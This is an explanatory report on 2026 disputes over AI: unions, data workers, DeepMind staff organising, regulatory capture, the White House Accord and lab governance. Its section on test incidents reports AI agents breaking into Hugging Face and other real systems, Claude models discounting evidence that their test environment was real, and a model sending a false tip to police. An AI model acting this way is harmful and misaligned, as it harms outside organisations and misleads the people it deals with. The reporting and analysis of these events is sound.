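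Construction unions have good reason to want more data centers. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) reports a local official's estimate that data centers supply at least 40% of the hours that building trades members work in and around Columbus, Ohio. For one electricians' local in the Washington, D.C., area, the share is at least half. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years but was assembling a class of more than 200, because data centers need power stations.

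In September several of these unions joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data center operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that the group planned its first campaigns in seven states. It offers to help officials write standards for data centers, hoping to avoid moratoria. In the alliance's own Ohio poll, 67% of respondents viewed data centers unfavourably and 18% favourably, but opinion reversed once the centers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The poll has the same weakness as the AFL-CIO's, because respondents had no reason to consider what the promises would cost or to doubt that they would be kept.

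Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told AP that refusing the work would achieve nothing because "the data centers would still be getting built". That may be true of one union acting alone, but the unions have also lobbied against a moratorium in Maine, new standards in Illinois and an end to Virginia's tax exemption, which they would not need to do if nothing could stop the building. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, said it had been hard to win fellow Democrats' support for a bill regulating data centers while it competed with a union-backed alternative that she considers weaker.

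Other unions represent workers whose jobs are affected by AI. Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, told the AFL-CIO's 2026 convention in Minneapolis that the promise of easier work "has rung hollow". Brown blamed billionaires with "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck and delivery drivers, want a human operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck.

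The obvious explanation for the split among unions is that those whose members build AI's infrastructure support it, while those whose members it might replace do not. Arthur Wheaton, a labour scholar at Cornell University, gives roughly this explanation in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). He says unions often accept technology that comes with training and leaves jobs intact, but "if it's replacing people, they don't want anything to do with it".

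This explains most of the pattern, but it fits the nurses less well. Hospitals still need nurses, and part of Brown's complaint was that software would take over the skilled parts of the job and leave staff following instructions. The construction unions' interest in any one site is also temporary. CoreWeave's data center in Kenilworth, for example, needs far more people to build it than the roughly 40 the company told the planning board it would employ there.

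The split is also narrower than it looks. The convention passed a resolution telling politicians that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people but not both. But Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other leaders there opposed a national moratorium on data centers, which Lynch called part of the country's digital infrastructure. A federation can consistently want many data centers and strict limits on how employers use the AI models that run in them. Residents who want to stop a data center will still often find union members supporting it. In Joliet, Illinois, union members held signs that read "vote yes for union jobs".

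### The dispute over driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are the clearest case of a union trying to keep an AI product out of use, and of the objection that such unions protect their members in ways that harm everyone else.

In February 2026 the Teamsters in California asked the state to suspend the licence of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The union called the incident a "horrifying wake-up call", but the incident was a rather weak safety argument for a suspension. The child ran out from behind a large vehicle, the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before contact, and the child was not hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban* (2026). Waymo estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles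 an hour.

The next fight was over driverless trucks. California has more than 130,000 freight drivers, and in April its Department of Motor Vehicles lifted its ban on autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,001 pounds. Manufacturers must complete 500,000 miles at each stage of certification, including tests with a safety driver. The Teamsters sued in August. California is supposed to do a detailed economic assessment of any rule whose costs or benefits would exceed $50 million in a year. The union's lawyer, Julie Dickinson, told the Los Angeles Times that the trucking rule would cost more than $280 million in its first year and that the department had kept the public "in the dark".

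Critics of the union begin with the deaths that human drivers cause. Bomey reports that Chris Urmson, who runs the autonomous truck company Aurora, called trucking "a very dangerous job" with many health problems and said the Teamsters' campaign was misguided. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that truckers fall asleep or drive while distracted, and that automation could create jobs in fleet operations, maintenance and logistics. If driverless vehicles are safer, each year of delay means more deaths, mostly of people who are not union members.

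The best evidence that driverless vehicles are safer than human drivers comes from robotaxis. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared about 57 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers and found far fewer crashes that caused injury. Waymo was evaluating its own product, but the dataset was large and the journal is peer-reviewed. The result is much weaker evidence about the safety of a loaded truck travelling at 65 miles an hour on a motorway.

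In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses the union of talking about safety to hide an effort to protect jobs. The original Teamsters drove horses, and when motor vehicles arrived the union retrained its members and recruited car drivers. Dalton thinks today's Teamsters should do the same.

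The union's reply has three parts of unequal strength, the first of which is about how these systems fail. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets, and Peter Finn, co-chair of the California Teamsters, asked what would happen if many more of them stopped during an earthquake. Injuries per mile don't measure this danger, because cars that run on the same software can all fail at once, which human drivers rarely do.

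The second complaint is about procedure, and each side is partly right. Dalton concedes that the complaint about the missing assessment may have merit, but objects that the union wants the old ban back and has not asked for the assessment. But Dickinson told the Los Angeles Times that the union wants the rules rescinded only until the state has done the assessment and consulted the public. Riggs, however, says that the department spent more than a year on proposals, public hearings and revisions, so the public was fairly well informed.

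The third part is about jobs, and the union is fairly open about this. Finn calls autonomous trucks "an existential threat to driving jobs". According to Teamsters Local 639's *DC Teamsters, Labor Coalition Demand City Council Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (2026), a driver named Demani Petron-King told the council in Washington, D.C., that driving pays for the family's bills and health care, and that the "well-being of people like me" should not be sacrificed for innovation. The union's proposed remedy also suggests that jobs matter more to it than safety. It would require a human operator at all times, whatever the crash record, whereas a union concerned only with safety would name a crash record good enough to do without the driver.

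The Teamsters have had considerable success with legislators but less with governors. Colorado's legislature passed a bill requiring human operators for commercial vehicles in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. Teamsters Local 455's *Colorado Teamsters Demand Statewide Referendum on Driverless Trucks* (2026) records that the union then asked lawmakers to put the question to voters because the decision "can't be made behind closed doors". By July 2026, according to Local 639, bills to legalise driverless vehicles had failed in every state that had considered one that year.

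In Massachusetts, workers did win a real say over an AI product. The App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 people who drive for services such as Uber and Lyft. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the governor dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services after the union's leaders and other unions met the state's economic development secretary. Passengers, and people whom human drivers will injure, had no comparable organisation, and the public learned of the decision months later. A referendum like the one the Colorado Teamsters wanted would at least let all of these people vote.

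### Data workers

Some of the strongest complaints come from people who work in the AI industry. Data workers label data, rate model answers or moderate content for AI systems, and most often work for a contractor rather than a lab.

In January 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and child sexual abuse so that it could build a filter for ChatGPT. Sama, an American outsourcing company, employed the workers, who took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors. Several workers told *TIME* that the material had scarred them and that counselling was rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed.

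The main Kenyan court cases concern Facebook, for which Sama moderated content from the same city. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022 over working conditions and his dismissal, which he said was for organising a union. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 after they lost their jobs in a change of contractor. A psychiatrist later diagnosed over 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it neither employed the moderators nor operated in the country. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed the cases against Meta to go ahead, but did not decide whether the moderators' claims were justified.

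Kenyan workers have also organised outside court. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union, and in early 2025 data labellers founded their own association. A lab can move labelling work to another contractor or country at short notice, a difficulty for these groups that truck drivers mostly do not face.

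American raters earn far more but describe a similar distance from the company whose product they improve. *WIRED* reported in September 2025 that over 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI products had lost their jobs the previous month, during a dispute over pay and conditions. They worked through a contractor, GlobalLogic, which paid its own expert raters $28 to $32 an hour, while raters hired through other firms earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Some raters suspected that they had been training an automated system to replace them, and internal documents seemed to confirm this. At least two complained to the federal labour board that GlobalLogic had dismissed them unfairly. Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their conditions.

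This answer is legally conventional, and it is also why these workers feel shut out. GlobalLogic can change a rater's pay, but Google sets the task, the deadline and the budget. The Kenyan litigation matters to data workers in other countries because it tests whether a company can set the terms of work in this way without being held responsible for them.

### Employees of AI labs

Lab employees are among the best-paid workers in any industry, so they complain almost entirely about who decides. Their most organised protests concern military use of AI, while resignations over catastrophic risk belong more to the dispute about oversight.

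Google's staff can build on a precedent from 2018, when thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nothing prevented the company from withdrawing that promise, however. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google removed it from its website in February 2025.

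In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that the terms permit any lawful use. The contract reportedly excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but it gives Google no veto over what the government does. More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others accepted similar contracts. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon responded by telling the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

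In May, British employees of Google DeepMind asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted it to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, restore the old promise, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% of CWU members who voted at DeepMind backed the request, and that staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve products such as Gemini. The 98% figure covers only people who had already joined the union, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize".

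Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot on recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports a CWU official's complaint that management treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith.

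In an article sympathetic to the organisers, Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff in London would vote soon. Steinhorn puts the number of employees concerned at 1,200, compared with about 1,000 in earlier reports. A simple majority of those voting would be enough.

Winning the ballot might not get the organisers what they want. British law obliges an employer that loses to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind argues that its obligations would end there. The company could refuse a union request to discuss the Pentagon contract. The organisers' real strength is that Google would struggle to replace them. They have some evidence for this in the case of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned over military contracts in October. Liguori also published DeepMind's employment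 contract, which bars staff for life from disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now wants to amend that clause retroactively.

It is harder to say whether staff should have a veto over military work. Google's engineers in London, unlike the American government, are not elected. If the objection to AI labs is that a few unelected people make decisions for everyone, giving some of those decisions to staff does not resolve it. The demand for an individual right to refuse avoids this problem, because an engineer who declines to work on a targeting system is not deciding for anyone else. The objection would apply more strongly to an ethics body with power over contracts, unless its members included outsiders with some public mandate.

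The ballot could also fail. In November, British staff at the video game company Rockstar Games voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's organisers had also campaigned for months among well-qualified technical staff, though the company is not an AI lab and its dispute did not concern weapons. Other unions are still recruiting at Google. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* reports that Google has agreed to let Prospect, another British union, hold sessions for staff in its offices, as required by a law in force since 30 October.

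## The case that oversight of AI is captured or powerless

People with no say in an AI lab's decisions might still accept them if they believed that someone independent was checking the lab. Many critics do not believe this. Some think the overseers serve the industry they are supposed to check, which economists call regulatory capture. Others think the overseers mean well but cannot stop anything.

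The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry has far more at stake in its own regulation than any single voter does, so it works harder to shape the rules and usually gets ones that suit it. The rules may be weak, or so strict that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them. In the case of AI, critics on the left mostly fear weak rules, while those on the right and in parts of the technology industry mostly fear strict ones.

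### What the critics allege

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Trump administration lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight, a view shared by many on the left. He also wrote that "Power does not regulate itself" in an article on the administration's national AI policy framework.

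An industry can write its own rules by helping to design the tests. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies making voluntary promises that year wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same objection to a proposal for federal oversight, under which the government's testing centre would work with the firms it was testing to develop ways to measure dangerous abilities. An innocent reason for such arrangements is that many of the people who know how to test these models work for the labs.

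People also move between the industry and the government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as President Trump's AI adviser. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. According to PPC Land (2026), a draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. A consultant quoted there says Trump put off signing it after objections from industry figures, including Sacks. The order Trump signed in June allowed up to 30 days. Trump's own explanation, reported in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, was that he did not want the government to slow innovation, which is compatible with the consultant's account.

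Critics also cite donations, which are poor evidence of capture by themselves. Google, Amazon and Meta donate to the Brookings Institution, the think tank that publishes Wheeler's attacks on them. Control over what officials discuss may matter more. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a way the industry influences regulation.

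On the right, Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The supposed mechanism is that a safety audit might cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs Google, so a large lab that warns of catastrophe and asks for mandatory audits could be asking for protection from competitors. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to make modern AI possible, rejects this. He argues that slowing down would cost the large companies enormous sums, according to Standart's Bulgarian report *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*.

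Bengio's answer is incomplete, because a rule that is expensive for a large company can still help it by driving smaller competitors out of business. A better answer is that lawmakers can exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Some conservatives object instead to the values that safety staff build into models. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying what the order called "woke AI". Abiri similarly complains that private companies write a model's principles without public authority, but this complaint applies whatever the principles' political slant.

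Insiders more often complain of powerlessness. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and argues, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), that competition makes every leading lab underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". If so, even a talented and sincere safety team can lose the arguments that matter. A lab that admits outside evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see and publish, or decline to invite them again. Benton nevertheless left to join one such evaluator, METR, so he presumably thinks outside checks are worth something.

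### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

All these critics can cite the most prominent recent attempt at American oversight, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the single page of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Trump praised the accord's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

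Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* sets out the Accord's four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced dates for these layers on 3 December.

| Layer | What it is for | Who does the work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring models' abilities and alignment, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keeping models out of systems they should not enter | The company | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
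| Internal team | Making sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Company staff | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assessing independently whether the controls work | An outside body that the company hires | Hire it by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receiving the others' reports and making sure that someone fixes any problems | Independent members of the company's board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

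The Accord's design resembles the system for checking company accounts, in which a firm has financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But American law also requires listed companies to publish their audited accounts, a public board sets standards for the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has no equivalent of these safeguards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies need not publish the audits.

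The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and several others attended but did not sign. Apart from Trump, everyone Hindustan Times lists at the meeting comes from a technology company. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, summarised the result in part as "We agree not to give the public a voice", according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

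Five days later Trump announced the task force on which Kupor sits. Its duties include dealing with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, so it may give some outsiders a hearing. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* does not list unions among these groups. It also reports that nothing released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord. The task force's report is due within 120 days of its creation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

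In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, explains why the Accord is legally weak. When CFIUS negotiates an agreement with a company, the law requires terms that officials can verify and enforce. The Accord mostly records that the signatories "believe" each company "should" do things, and nobody can break a promise of that kind. The official finds the word "will" only in a commitment to meet regularly and establish standards.

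This reading is slightly too harsh. In the full text, carried in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies also declare themselves "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The December dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, because it will be clear by January whether each has hired an auditor. The companies still largely decide what the auditor must look for, and Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects that they can define safety on their own terms.

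The Accord therefore supports the charge that industry writes its own rules, but it does not fit the simple story that companies demanded weak rules and got them. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for regulation of every leading American lab, with mandatory transparency, outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit such evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". These statements do not prove sincerity, since companies can safely ask for laws they expect a president to refuse. But they do suggest that the White House's own dislike of regulation caused much of what critics attribute to lobbying.

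The charge that safety rules protect incumbents has less support here, because the Accord places no duties on companies that have not signed it, so a start-up can ignore it. That would change if Congress made the same four layers compulsory for everyone.

### The secret testing framework

The government's testing of models is a better example for critics on the right. Under the June executive order, labs can voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. Officials finished the framework for these reviews around the end of July. On 4 August they told a handful of invited firms that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Uninvited firms might stay out because they did not know what taking part involved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto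 licensing regime".

Neither the government nor the labs have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Altman has confirmed that OpenAI submitted a model, and he called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot judge whether it was.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued four agencies. A White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by arguing that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. The list of withheld records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All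 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of the cyberattacks a model can carry out would help attackers. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could withhold such details and still publish its definition of a covered model and its criteria. If it publishes neither, people can suspect that a lab passed because of its political connections, or failed for lack of them.

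People who distrust AI oversight can already point to one case. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. The American government is evidently not powerless, since it can stop a model, but its testing centre cannot. Secret rules and enforcement by another part of government would make the centre harder to respect.

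### The 2026 test incidents

By the time of the Accord, many people had more immediate reasons to doubt the labs' controls. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Benton puts the number of agents in the hundreds. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

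Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test.

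Disclosure times varied considerably. OpenAI was fairly quick. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, and by 4 August OpenAI was announcing two more breaches, Semafor reports. Anthropic took much longer to disclose that a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic made this public on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

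Disclosure matters because victims may have no other way to learn what happened. PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations whose systems the models entered never noticed. A law that set a deadline for disclosure would help, but it would have to define which incidents count. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents, and four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

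The incidents probably damaged confidence in the overseers more than any theory of capture did. Every existing check, from the labs' safety teams to the government's testing staff, had failed to prevent them. In a CBS News poll from around the time of the September resignations, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure appropriate use of AI. One poll cannot separate the effect of the incidents from distrust of Washington, which was already high in Pew's February survey.

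### The resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote in posts that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

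Coxon had worked on the early training of models, not on checking them, so the resignation is stronger evidence of what people inside the labs fear than of how oversight works there. David Robinson knew more about oversight, having spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its main safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an *Atlantic* essay in early October, he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wants the labs to borrow from fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

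OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Its announcement days earlier that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns gave this some support. But its safety staff was in some disorder. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that the head of safety had left and that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

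The worry extends well beyond the people who resigned in protest, whose essays are not a representative sample of staff opinion. CBS News reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of development.

People disagree about whether worried employees should leave. Yoshua Bengio's open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), was addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. In it, he admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. A month later he told CBS News that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

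An objection to Bengio's advice is that the Accord's internal teams need exactly the people he wants to leave the labs. If they go, the labs will probably keep building with fewer staff willing to object. His advice makes more sense if Benton is right that competition overrides those objections anyway. In that case, safety staff mainly make a lab look more careful than it is, and they could do more good at an outside evaluator or a regulator.

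### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have unusual structures that should in principle let someone put safety before profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with roughly a quarter of the business and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, obtained a promise that on safety matters the directors of the business would consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

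Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubt that the foundation is independent of the company it controls. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards. OpenAI's history also shows that formal power can be ineffective. After the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

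Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose most of the company's directors. The trustees cannot stop a release themselves and would have to act through those directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not published how large that majority must be, so outsiders could not tell how secure the trust's powers were.

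Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. In its leaked prospectus, as Basu describes it, the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Trustees who wanted to delay a profitable model would now have to disappoint many shareholders. They might do so, but the trust has had no public test comparable to OpenAI's in 2023.

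A test would not satisfy everyone, because the trust gets its authority from the company that created it, as Meta's Oversight Board does, and voters cannot remove its trustees.

### The case for the overseers

Defenders of the present system can argue that evaluators learn most about a model from inside the lab, before its release and with help from its developers. Labs may become less helpful if they expect punishment for whatever the evaluators find. This is a reason for tact, but it doesn't show that access must be voluntary. American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's books, and banks cooperate partly because they can't refuse. Amodei's own proposal would have made outside evaluators compulsory.

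Voluntary promises can also become law. Companies at the Seoul summit in 2024 promised to publish safety plans, and the following year California made such plans compulsory for the largest developers. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Kupor told an interviewer that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, and suggested that officials could verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, El Cronista reports.

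Other institutions can act without waiting for an AI law. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. On the day of the Accord, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bank supervisors and courts do not need a lab's permission to act, but they deal mainly with the damage a model does, not with the decision to build it.

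The labs' best defence is probably that they disclosed their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic could have kept quiet about at least some of the break-ins, especially those the victims had not noticed, and Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had just accused their employer of recklessness. Companies that had captured their overseers would have little reason to embarrass themselves. But the public then has to rely on companies' willingness to keep disclosing failures, and every disclosure that brings a lawsuit or hostile headlines gives the next company a reason to say less. A legal duty to report would remove much of the temptation to stay quiet and protect honest labs from looking worse than secretive ones.

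## The case that the hostility is mistaken or will pass

Many people in the AI industry think the public's distrust is mistaken, and if they are right, disclosures and audits would be the wrong remedy. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that executives at several AI labs were surprised by the hostility and saw AI as just as inevitable as the internet. A consultant to several AI companies writes in Spin Class' *The PR Backlash to Big Tech's Villain Era* that most of these companies seem to regard the backlash as a period "to be ridden out".

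People who think the hostility is mistaken argue that AI has already helped most of its users, while the worst harms the public fears have not happened. In their view, people are afraid largely because prominent figures, including the heads of AI companies, keep predicting disaster. They also say that earlier generations feared machines that their grandchildren came to depend on, and that each year of delay means less growth and fewer medical treatments and gives China time to catch up.

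Whether the hostility is mistaken and whether it will pass are separate questions, because people can hold on to a mistaken fear for decades and can get used to a real harm.

### Whether AI leaders frightened the public

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made this case all year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that in January 2026 he said a "doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage and was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear* reports that by the summer he was urging other AI leaders to admit that sweeping job losses had not appeared.

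Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, blames the hostility on "Doomers" and extreme forecasts that did not come true, according to TechRadar's *This is not fun and games…*. President Trump said in September that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen (Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*).

Some of the industry's critics accept part of this diagnosis. The economist Paul Krugman begins his list of reasons for the hostility with the companies' own forecasts (Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*). In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks AI leaders made such forecasts to impress investors and to scare other businesses into buying. The Republican senator John Curtis complained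 that AI executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI's value to the public (Curi, 2026, in *Washington's message to AI execs*).

The timing only partly fits this explanation. American concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a letter comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. But ChatGPT was also new then, so the polls cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the product. Pew's national figure hardly moved after Amodei's forecast about jobs. Concern did keep rising among adults under 30, and McClain and Park found that the share of them expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. A forecast about entry-level jobs might well frighten the people who apply for them, but so might a year of unsuccessful applications.

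Extinction does not seem to be the public's main worry either. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, a month after some of the loudest warnings. A third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs and 73% that it would hack secure computer systems.

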